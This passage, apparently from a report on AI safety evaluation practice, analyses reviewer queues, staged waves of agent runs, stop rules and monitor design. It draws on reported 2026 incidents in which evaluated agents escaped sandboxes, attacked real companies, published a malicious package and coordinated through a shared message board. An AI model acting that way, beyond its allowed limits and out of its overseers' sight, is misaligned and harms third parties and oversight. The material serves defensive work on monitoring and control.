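| 15 flags an hour | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 17 flags an hour | 54 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 360 flags at once | 9.9 hours | 7.4 hours |

At 15 flags an hour, the four reviewers would be idle 37.5% of the time. That idle time keeps the wait at two minutes, though a manager might see it as waste. Reading all 360 flags within an hour would take 60 people. It is much easier to avoid the burst, or to have other trained staff on call, than to pay 60 people to be ready for it.

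### What monitors and pauses can fix

One objection is that transcripts need not wait for a person to give them a first check. An evaluator can run an automated monitor beside every agent, so each transcript is checked immediately however many runs are active. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding work is a successful example. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it checked tens of millions of transcripts in five months and passed on about 1,000 moderately serious alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, which one person could read in a little over an hour at ten minutes each.

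Agent evaluations may produce many more flags, especially cyber tests, where attacks are part of the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Three reviewers who together clear 18 an hour would need 23 days of round-the-clock work to review them.

A second monitor could screen the first one's flags. If it closed 5 of every 17, reviewers would receive 12 an hour, and the wait would fall from 54 minutes to 4. However, reviewers would miss any real incident that it closed by mistake. If both monitors use the same model, they may well misclassify the same transcripts.

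The other objection is that a flagged run can be paused. Besanson's design suspends an action until an operator rules on it, and denies it if no ruling comes in time. In one example, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for approval. A pause like this prevents a bad run from doing further harm while its flag is in the queue, so the wait delays testing but doesn't make it less safe.

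Pausing flagged runs also keeps the queue under control, since paused runs produce no new flags. If 360 runs each produced a flag every 20 hours and kept running while awaiting review, flags would arrive at a rate equal to the reviewers' capacity and the queue would never settle. If flagged runs pause, the queue settles with about 15 runs paused at a time and a mean wait of around 45 minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends setting a maximum review load and then slowing agents down, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers when flags exceed it.

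But in the burst, all 360 runs stop for about 10 hours on average, losing about 3,600 hours of run time in total, although only 18 of them have done anything wrong. Login sessions and simulated targets may expire during the pause, so some harmless runs could fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Since flags are more common when an agent does something that looks dangerous, these failures could lower the scores that a safety decision depends on. Evaluators would need to stop the clock during a pause, save the whole environment and report which runs they interrupted.

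Pausing a run also doesn't undo harm that has already happened or affect other runs. A message the paused agent left on a shared server stays readable, and a program it started elsewhere may keep running. If nobody has read a flag by the deadline, resuming the run automatically means that a long enough queue disables the safeguard, while ending the run loses results. Besanson's choice to deny the action is safer, but in the three-reviewer example, about 43% of flags wait more than ten minutes when 15 arrive per hour. A ten-minute limit would therefore block many harmless actions, although fewer than 43%, because each denial would shorten the queue.

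### Why linked runs break the formula

The Erlang formula works when arrivals are independent of one another. Hospital scans nearly meet this condition, because patients usually fall ill independently. In the 2025 study of lung scans, the times between arrivals on a given day almost perfectly fitted the pattern the formula assumes.

When agents in linked runs copy one another or get stuck on the same impossible task, the monitor may flag many of them within minutes.

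If flags arrive in groups of 20, with a new group every 80 minutes on average, the rate is still 15 an hour and utilisation is still 83%, but the mean wait rises from 14 minutes to about 3 hours and 20 minutes. A manager who checks only the daily total would see nothing wrong. The average arrival rate is therefore a poor basis for staffing an evaluation whose runs can influence one another. It would be better to plan for more flags than arrived in the busiest hour of earlier evaluations.

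The attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of how large a burst can be. METR counted roughly 700 agents, and if a monitor had flagged each one once on the afternoon of July 11, three reviewers would have needed 39 hours to read the flags. Many of the runs stopped early the next morning, before reviewers working in order would have opened most of the flags. They probably would not have needed to read them all, because a few transcripts would have shown that something was badly wrong.

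Grouping related flags can make a burst manageable. If the three reviewers treat each group of 20 as one case and spend 30 minutes on it, they have almost no queue. But a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a case then dismisses 20 flags instead of one. The grouping software may also fail to detect that flags are related, especially if agents reach the same server through different accounts. Even if it does fail, an evaluator could respond to a sudden rise in flags by pausing every run that shares a server or a task, before anyone has finished reading the first flag.

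## Starting runs in stages

Besides adding reviewers to shorten the queue of flags, an evaluator can limit how many runs start before anyone has seen the first results. People often confuse three ways of doing this.

A cap limits the number of active runs. With a cap of 100, once 100 runs are active, a new one starts only when another finishes. A staggered start spaces out the launches, for example by ten seconds. With waves, the evaluator starts a group of runs, waits for them to finish, checks what happened and then decides whether to start the next group.

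Caps and staggered starts ease the load on servers and reviewers, and a cap also leaves fewer runs active when an alarm goes off. But only waves make each new group of runs wait for the previous group's results. With the other two methods, new runs keep starting whether or not anyone has looked at the earlier ones. For example, with a cap of 100, an evaluation of 1,000 one-hour runs finishes in ten hours. If the first run attacks an outside company and nobody notices until the next day, the other 999 go ahead as planned.

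### The London drug trial

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The infusions started ten minutes apart, beginning at 8:00, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Volunteers were told in the information sheet that the times would be staggered "for practical reasons".

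*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men developed a severe headache, typically an hour after their infusion and never sooner than 50 minutes. The sixth man received the drug at 9:00, an hour after the first, so all six had been dosed by the time anyone was likely to feel ill. All six became critically ill within 16 hours, though all survived.

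The organisers also planned to run the trial in waves, with four groups of eight, each on a higher dose than the last, and at least 14 days between groups. That gap protected the 24 volunteers in the later groups, because the regulator suspended the trial the day after the first group started, though the ten-minute gaps between starts within that group protected nobody.

A longer gap between volunteers would have helped only if staff could recognise the problem before the next infusion. All six men had back pain within 95 minutes, so a two-hour gap would have given staff a warning, but a headache and a sore back are easy to dismiss. Blood pressure fell three and a half to nearly five hours after the infusions. An outside laboratory analysed blood samples eight hours after the infusions, too late to guide the early treatment. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that organisers justify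 the interval between volunteers in advance and specify how long laboratory results will take. The gap between waves of agent runs must likewise be long enough for misbehaviour to appear and for someone to recognise it.

One clear case can be enough to stop. In the drug trial, all six treated men had reactions and neither of the two men on placebo did. Such reactions almost never follow a placebo, so nobody doubted that the drug was to blame, even though a common statistical test gives a p-value of 0.036, which is fairly weak evidence. Likewise, an evaluator who finds an agent attacking a real company doesn't need a second case to establish a pattern.

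CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose in trials of this type to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else. The European Medicines Agency's current *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* similarly calls for organisers to normally give the drug to one person in each group, observe that person and review the data before treating the rest. Another person may receive a placebo at the same time. Organisers need a scientific reason to depart from this procedure.

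The agency also expects a review of all earlier groups before the next one starts, because some harm appears late. For example, organisers might approve a higher dose based on 48 hours of data, and an earlier volunteer might then fall ill on the seventh day. The protocol may let organisers extend a review, but they need formal approval to shorten one. Evaluators facing a release deadline could use the same rule.

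Later groups can be larger as confidence grows. *Double-blind, placebo-controlled first in human study to investigate an oral vaccine* describes a trial in which one patient at each dose received the vaccine first, followed by two more patients and, at some doses, another three.

Software companies do much the same when they send an update to a small share of computers, watch for crashes and then widen the release. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped these steps and sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. A small first release would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because computers crashed almost as soon as they loaded the update.

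### How large the first wave should be

Giving TGN1412 to one volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger, because everyone who received it fell ill. Agents usually misbehave in only some runs, so the first wave of an evaluation needs more than one run.

If a fault appears in a share *p* of independent runs, the earlier formula for at least one incident also gives the size of the first wave. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the evaluator needs

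*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

AISI found unsanctioned action in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, the first wave needs 36 runs.

But the 8.2% combines seven models with different incident rates. A first wave would need 13 runs at Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43, and 104 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1 in 35. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, so a first wave drawn only from them would probably have had none. If all nine Mythos 5 incidents stemmed from one agent, its rate for isolated runs is 1 in 43, and a first wave would need 128 runs.

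The first wave also has to resemble the rest of the evaluation. OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. A first wave that leaves out such tasks, for example by including only short, easy ones, could show no problems and still provide little evidence about the rest.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the plausible incident rate after a wave with no incidents. That limit is the rate *p* at which *n* runs would have a 5% chance of producing no incidents. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is roughly 3/*n*. After 36 runs without an incident, the true rate could still be about 8%. If the evaluator then started the other 964 runs of a 1,000-run evaluation together, about 77 could have an incident.

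This bound assumes that the check finds every incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs that found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic (2026) later reported a further incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. If a check finds only 70% of incidents, the bound becomes 3/(0.7*n*), and 36 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

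Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a first wave of 36 has less than a 0.2% chance of containing an incident. But the underlying fault was much easier to find. The test machines had internet access that Anthropic believed was closed, and someone could have discovered this without running an agent, by trying to open an outside connection from one of the machines. A first check should therefore look for unsafe conditions as well as bad behaviour.

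Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed and the task can be solved. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because the evaluation itself may involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

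### A plan for 1,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator has to do 1,000 four-hour runs with cyber filters off and splits them into waves. Each wave runs from 9:00 to 13:00, which leaves the afternoon for the check. Reviewers read all flags and a random sample of unflagged runs, examine the logs of any shared service, and make sure nothing from the wave remains.

| Day | Runs started | Total | If every run is clean, the true rate is probably below |
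|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| 2 | 36 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 160 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The four runs on the first day can reveal faults that affect almost every run. The last two waves are each four times as large as the number of runs completed before them. If *n* runs have finished without an incident, the incident rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the next 4*n* runs should have at most about 4*n* × 3/*n* = 12 incidents on average. An evaluator who considers 12 too many can make each wave only as large as the completed total, which lowers the figure to about 3 but extends the evaluation from four days to seven.

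The runs would take four hours if all started together and 167 days if done one at a time. The next table compares the expected number of incidents if the evaluator stops permanently after the first wave with an incident. The figures hold if runs are independent, checks find every incident and runs already under way finish.

| Share of runs with an incident | All at once | Four growing waves | Chance of stopping before the last wave |
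|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 82 | 2.9 | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.85 | 18% |

Growing waves are most useful when faults are common. At the 8.2% rate, ten equal waves of 100 runs would have about 8 incidents, because the first wave is larger than the first growing wave. At a 1% rate, equal waves would have only 1.6 incidents, compared with 2.5 for growing waves, but an evaluation with no incidents would need ten checks instead of four. Growing waves therefore suit a new model or set-up, when the evaluator knows little about the rate.

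The evaluator should write the stop conditions before the first run starts. For this evaluation, they might be:

- If an agent acts against a system outside its task, stop every run.
- If an agent reaches the internet or another run when the set-up should prevent it, stop every run, even if it has done no harm.
- If two agents in one wave try to leave their sandboxes and fail, let the wave finish but hold the next one until someone has explained the attempts.
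- If part of a run's log is missing, don't count that run as clean.

The third condition follows the European Medicines Agency, which requires a halt after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less dangerous reactions in two people in the same group. Setting the exact thresholds takes judgement, but people can easily find reasons to ignore vague ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

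After a wave fails, an evaluator could restart with a small one instead of resuming at the same size. The European agency similarly doesn't allow organisers to repeat a dose that has triggered a stop. The count of clean runs should return to zero after a repair, because the earlier runs tested a different set-up.

Staging can distort comparisons between models that run on different days. The Royal Statistical Society describes a laboratory study in which all the apparent differences between five types of cancer came from the six dates on which researchers ran the samples. Including every model in every wave mostly avoids this problem and tests every model's behaviour early.

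### When a clean wave misleads

The calculations above assume that agents behave the same way in large and small waves, which may be wrong if they can communicate. In the earlier message-board example, a misbehaving run reached 0.4% of active runs, and 40% of those copied it. With 160 active runs, each case leads to 0.26 more on average and the copying dies out, but with 800, each leads to 1.28 more and the copying can keep growing. Three clean waves would therefore be poor evidence that the fourth will be clean. A small wave can also miss a server that fails only under heavy load, as OpenAI's package server apparently did on July 4.

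The evaluator can cap the last 800 runs at 160 at a time, so that the number of active runs never exceeds a level that has already passed a check. This takes 20 hours instead of four, and it only works against copying if the evaluator also clears the board as runs finish. A better precaution is to try passing a harmless marker between runs, because the evaluator needs only two runs to find a path between sandboxes, even if misbehaviour needs hundreds to spread along it.

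Long runs delay every check. If runs last three days and each check takes a day, the four waves take 16 days. Checking after the first few hours would be faster but might miss the worst behaviour, since the timeline Willison reproduces covers 34.5 hours. Cutting the first wave's runs short might miss it too, because agents may turn to worse options later, after they run out of legitimate ones.

One compromise is to start a new wave each day while reviewers continue to follow the older runs. The evaluation then finishes in about a week. But if a fault appears only on the third day of a run, the evaluator will have started 200 runs before seeing it in the first four, compared with only four runs under the slower plan. For a cyber test on the open internet, the slower plan may be worth the extra nine days.

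Carryover is a particular problem for waves because each wave can leave something behind for a larger one to find. Drug trials have a similar problem when a volunteer takes part in more than one group, so the European Medicines Agency requires a washout period in between to let the effects of the earlier dose wear off. Waiting is not enough for agents, so the evaluator has to rebuild shared servers, cancel unfinished operations and revoke any credentials the agents could have copied.

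Public websites are harder to clean. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, but an evaluator can't count on arranging that between every pair of waves. Preventing agents from posting is easier. Cleaning also can't undo what a model has learned, so an evaluator who trains the model further between waves should treat it as a new model.

OpenAI's restart in July shows why people need to diagnose the problem correctly during a pause. Before resuming on July 7, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to the package server. But the people leading its response had not understood how important the message board was, and agents had a new one the next day.

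Starting a small, closely watched group of runs on July 7 might have exposed part of the problem. Agents regained internet access within hours without needing the board, so someone watching the server's outgoing traffic could have seen it. The board would have been harder to notice. Even a warning would have helped only if staff had stopped the evaluation, which they had not done in June.

Evaluators can test a diagnosis by having a few supervised agents repeat the tasks that caused the trouble. If the agents still try to get out through the server, the repair probably closed one route without removing the reason agents look for others.

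Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found transcripts suggesting that models had reached the internet. Before resuming its internal evaluations, the company moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts for other escapes, looking beyond the faulty environment that had prompted the pause. The search found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic also added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It restarted most of the training environments it had paused but kept some of the riskiest closed until staff could review them by hand.

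### Which evaluations merit staging

The Royal Statistical Society would allow simultaneous dosing only if organisers have made the case that the risk is low enough. For agent evaluations, that case is easiest to make when the agent can't reach real systems or data. In a customer-service test where every run loads its own simulated data and has no network access, the evaluator can check that the set-up works and then start all the runs together.

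Staging is most worthwhile when agents can reach the internet or a shared service, especially if their cyber filters are off or some tasks may be impossible. It is also more worthwhile when the model is new, even if the test is familiar. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Clean runs by an older model should not count towards the 3/*n* bound for its successor. If neither the model nor the set-up has changed since a large clean evaluation, the earlier results count, and the evaluator can start with a large wave.

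Many evaluations fall in between, such as a coding benchmark whose agents share a package server. Splitting the runs into two waves, with 36 on the first day and the rest on the second, would reveal most of the common faults and add one day. For faults that appear in one run in 1,000, even the four-wave plan prevents only about 0.15 incidents on average. Giving each run its own package server and no other network access would prevent more of these incidents, and the runs could still start together.

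## Who watches, and who can stop a run

Small waves and short queues reduce harm only if someone reads the flags and has the authority to stop the runs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each found that no live monitor had caught agents misbehaving in their cyber evaluations. All three have since changed how they test, though many of the changes they announced were still plans at the time.

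### Anthropic's six runs

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic's search of past evaluation runs, described earlier. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found all six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest run dated from April, so detection took as long as three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

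The runs used test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was online. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

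Running the evaluations in parallel explains little of what happened here. Anthropic describes no contact between the runs, and the four Opus runs probably went wrong in the same way because they had the same task and the same open connection. They could have attacked the same company even if Anthropic had run them a month apart.

Running the evaluations in waves would have helped only if someone had checked the first wave. Anthropic says it watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. More checking was feasible. The July search found all six runs within about a day, although it missed the January incident.

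### What the three organisations changed

Anthropic's new monitor for internal cyber evaluations blocks an attempted escape, ends the run, and then sends an alert. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor runs continuously too, and to keep them off the internet by default.

It also recommends that testers phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead a model to mistake real systems for part of the simulation.

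OpenAI's process, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), relies more on people. In its multi-stage monitor, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams can end the experiment. Under the rule mentioned earlier, they should pause it unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If staff had followed this rule for the July 19 alert, they would have paused the activity by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the 956 stored passwords and keys.

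OpenAI has also separated high-risk runs more strongly. Code from these runs must execute in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the wider computing cluster. OpenAI also removed the shared package server from the agents' environment. These steps address July's common-cause failure.

OpenAI lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but some of them were still in development. The position in August 2026 was roughly this:

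| Organisation | In place | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of reasoning in evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; round-the-clock paging; virtual machines for high-risk code | Automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page; a company-wide tool for halting evaluations; clearer rules on who can stop and restart runs |
| Anthropic | A monitor that ends cyber runs; stronger sandboxes for high-risk tests; rules for outside testers | Repairs to other sandbox misconfigurations; stricter criteria for dismissing flags |
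| AISI | Detailed network controls outside its cyber ranges; a policy that internet access needs a specific justification | The same controls inside cyber ranges; live monitoring that can block actions; more checks that tasks are solvable |

AISI's live monitoring would address the step that failed in its incident, since staff responded quickly once they had an alert. AISI also plans to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do if that happens.

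Better testing of the models themselves may not be enough. Anthropic later wrote that it had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added a test in which the agent is given a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

### A page more than a day before the breach

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so if the breach is dated from then, the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10. But agents had been on the internet since July 8, and on July 9 they ran their own code in a customer's application hosted on Modal, a cloud service. It is unclear from OpenAI's claim whether the page would have come early enough to prevent that.

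The hindsight noted earlier also makes this test weaker evidence than a trial. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every run would also have caught this incident, but staff would soon have ignored its alerts.

Even without hindsight, catching one incident would be weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that catches only 5% of incidents has a 5% chance of catching the first one, so a single catch cannot rule out a detection rate that low with 95% confidence.

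To test the monitor properly, OpenAI could stop adjusting it and ask people who did not build it to stage new kinds of incident among ordinary runs, without warning the staff on duty. It would then count the misses and false alarms, and measure how long people took to stop the runs. If the monitor caught all 20 independent staged incidents, its true detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably be above 86%.

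### What Inspect's limits are for

Evaluation software already limits concurrency, but it does so to suit the model provider's rate limits, not the people reading flags. By default, AISI's Inspect initially allows up to 20 simultaneous requests to each model. It doubles this limit until the provider first rejects requests for arriving too fast, or until the limit reaches 100. After a rejection, it cuts the limit by a fifth, then raises it by about 5% at a time as long as the provider keeps accepting requests.

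The number of samples running at once normally follows the same limit, so it rises with the provider's spare capacity even if reviewers are hours behind. Inspect runs one task at a time by default, but that task may contain hundreds of samples. AISI gives engineering reasons for these settings, such as speed and stability, but no safety reasons.

Evaluators can use concurrency limits for safety. Setting the maximum number of samples to 30 keeps a task to 30 runs at once. An operator can also lower the limit on model requests during an evaluation, and the change takes effect immediately. Lowering it slows the agents but does not stop them, and a program that an agent has already started in its sandbox can keep running while the agent waits for the model.

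The limits also don't cover a whole organisation. Three models tested together can have 300 requests in progress, and two teams that start Inspect separately each get their own allowance. If both teams' agents use the same package server, someone has to set a joint limit outside Inspect. AISI lists ways to observe live runs from another process and to end tasks early based on previous scores. To use early stopping for safety, an evaluator would need a score that measures misbehaviour as well as success.

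An evaluator could adjust the number of parallel runs to what its reviewers can handle, much as Inspect adjusts to the provider. It could begin with 20 runs, add more as long as reviewers open flags within ten minutes, and cut the limit by a fifth when they fall behind. This would work best for short runs, because a lower limit affects only new runs, and long runs already under way may have days to go.

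### How many runs the staff can handle

None of the posts by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI about their incidents and reforms gives a limit on simultaneous runs or a ratio of reviewers to runs. An evaluator can work out both from measurements. The following rule is for high-risk runs, such as those that have cyber filters turned off and can reach the internet or a shared service.

The first limit comes from reading capacity. Let *R* be the number of reviewers on duty and μ the number of flags each can read in an hour while still recognising, say, 90% of staged incidents. Let *f* be the number of flags that one active run produces per hour, and *u* the share of reviewers' time that the evaluator is willing to fill. The maximum number of simultaneous runs is then

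*c* = *uR*μ/*f*.

If three reviewers can each read six flags an hour and each run raises one flag every 20 hours, 240 runs would fill two-thirds of the reviewers' time, since (2/3 × 3 × 6)/(1/20) = 240. By the earlier queue calculation, a flag would wait about four minutes on average.

That is 80 runs per reviewer, but the ratio depends heavily on how often the monitor flags a run. One reviewer can cover only eight runs if each produces a flag every two hours, as a noisy cyber test might, but 8,000 if each produces one every 2,000 hours. A published ratio would therefore mean little without the flag rate and the share of staged incidents that the monitor catches.

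The second limit comes from the time it takes to stop. As shown earlier, a delay of *D* adds about *cpD*/*T* incidents after the first, where *p* is the chance of an incident in a run and *T* is its length. If the evaluator will accept at most *h* further incidents on average,

*c* = *hT*/(*pD*).

For four-hour runs with a 1% incident rate and a tolerance of half an incident, the two limits give:

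| Time from start of incident to full stop | Limit from delay | Limit from reading | Runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 800 | 240 | 240 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| 3 hours | 66 | 240 | 66 |

With a three-hour delay in stopping runs, hiring more reviewers would not allow any extra runs unless the reviewers also shortened the delay. The evaluator should first find out why stopping takes so long.

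Nobody knows the incident rate of a new model, so the evaluator should assume the highest rate that is plausible given the clean runs so far. After 40 clean runs, that rate is about 7.2%, and with a one-hour delay the evaluator can run only 27 at a time. The wave plan described earlier had 160 running at once on its third day because it allowed up to 12 incidents on average. Under the stricter limit, the evaluator could still finish those 160 runs in about a day.

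This rule allows very large evaluations, but only with strong evidence that incidents are rare. If each run raises one flag every 2,000 hours on average, three reviewers could read the flags from 24,000 simultaneous runs. If the runs last three days and stopping them takes an hour, incidents must occur in at most 0.15% of runs. Establishing that takes about 2,000 independent clean runs of the same model and set-up.

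Both limits assume that flags arrive at a steady rate and that runs don't influence one another. If agents share a server, a sudden burst of flags should trigger a pause regardless of the cap. The evaluator should also count all high-risk runs on that server towards one limit, including other teams' runs.

Long runs need far more staff than short ones. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping three on duty would take about 13 people, while three people could be enough for four-hour runs that start in the morning.

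### One person, and a rehearsal

On every shift, one named person should be able to stop all the runs without asking permission. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, while in July AISI ended all its runs before it knew which had gone wrong. Paging three teams improves the chance that someone answers, but each team may wait for another to decide.

The named person should not be responsible for the model's release date. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run they are worried about, but only the named person would have to decide what to do about the other runs. Restarting a run should be harder than stopping one and should require approval from a second person who has read the diagnosis. A deputy should take over if the named person does not answer within a few minutes, and software should pause the runs if neither answers. OpenAI was still building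 such an automatic stop in August.

The evaluator also needs to run drills, because the rule depends on *D* and an estimate of it may be hours too low. In a drill, someone stages a harmless incident at an unannounced time, sometimes on a weekend, and records when the monitor flags it, when a person recognises it and when the last run ends. After each drill, the evaluator updates the number of runs allowed.

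A full stop requires more than ending the runs. On July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas on the package server that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from starting again. OpenAI still did not find the last active copy from the research model's family until July 29. After a drill, staff should therefore check for programs still running, accounts the agents could still use, and copies of the model missing from the inventory.

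### Costs and release pressure

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, though this varies widely. If the same proportion applied to the $40,000 evaluation by Kapoor and colleagues, monitoring would add about $8,000. Delay may cost a developer more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. Many Astra training and evaluation workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems.

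False alarms are especially disruptive when a monitor ends runs automatically. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a run of 500 harmless actions has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of being ended by mistake. At one in 100,000, the chance is only 0.5%. For long runs with a less accurate monitor, it makes more sense to pause the run first and end it only if a person confirms the problem or nobody answers.

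A cap on runs based on flags also gives a team a reason to make its monitor less sensitive, since fewer flags allow more runs. Regular staged incidents would expose this change, because the monitor would begin to miss them. People who don't depend on the evaluation finishing on time should stage the incidents and set the cap.

Release pressure can push work beyond what reviewers can handle. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each one that its monitors flagged. In April it froze changes for about a month so its checks could catch up, rebuilt the process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Evaluation runs can outpace review in the same way, and a cap on runs would limit the work earlier and with less disruption than a freeze.

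### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Staff may find it hard to enforce a cap when it delays their own company's release, so it would help if an outsider could check compliance. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

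METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

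NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. However, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

There is a strong case for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so an ordinary pre-release test would not have covered it.

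Assessing a company's models and tests is a different job from watching live runs, and adding outside evaluators does not reduce the need for staff on call. Outside evaluators must also protect their own systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure, though METR believes they did not reach sensitive information.

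Embedded evaluators could help most by checking whether reviewers keep up with alerts. With access to alert logs, they could compare how long alerts wait and how many incidents are missed with the number of active runs. They could also observe unannounced drills.
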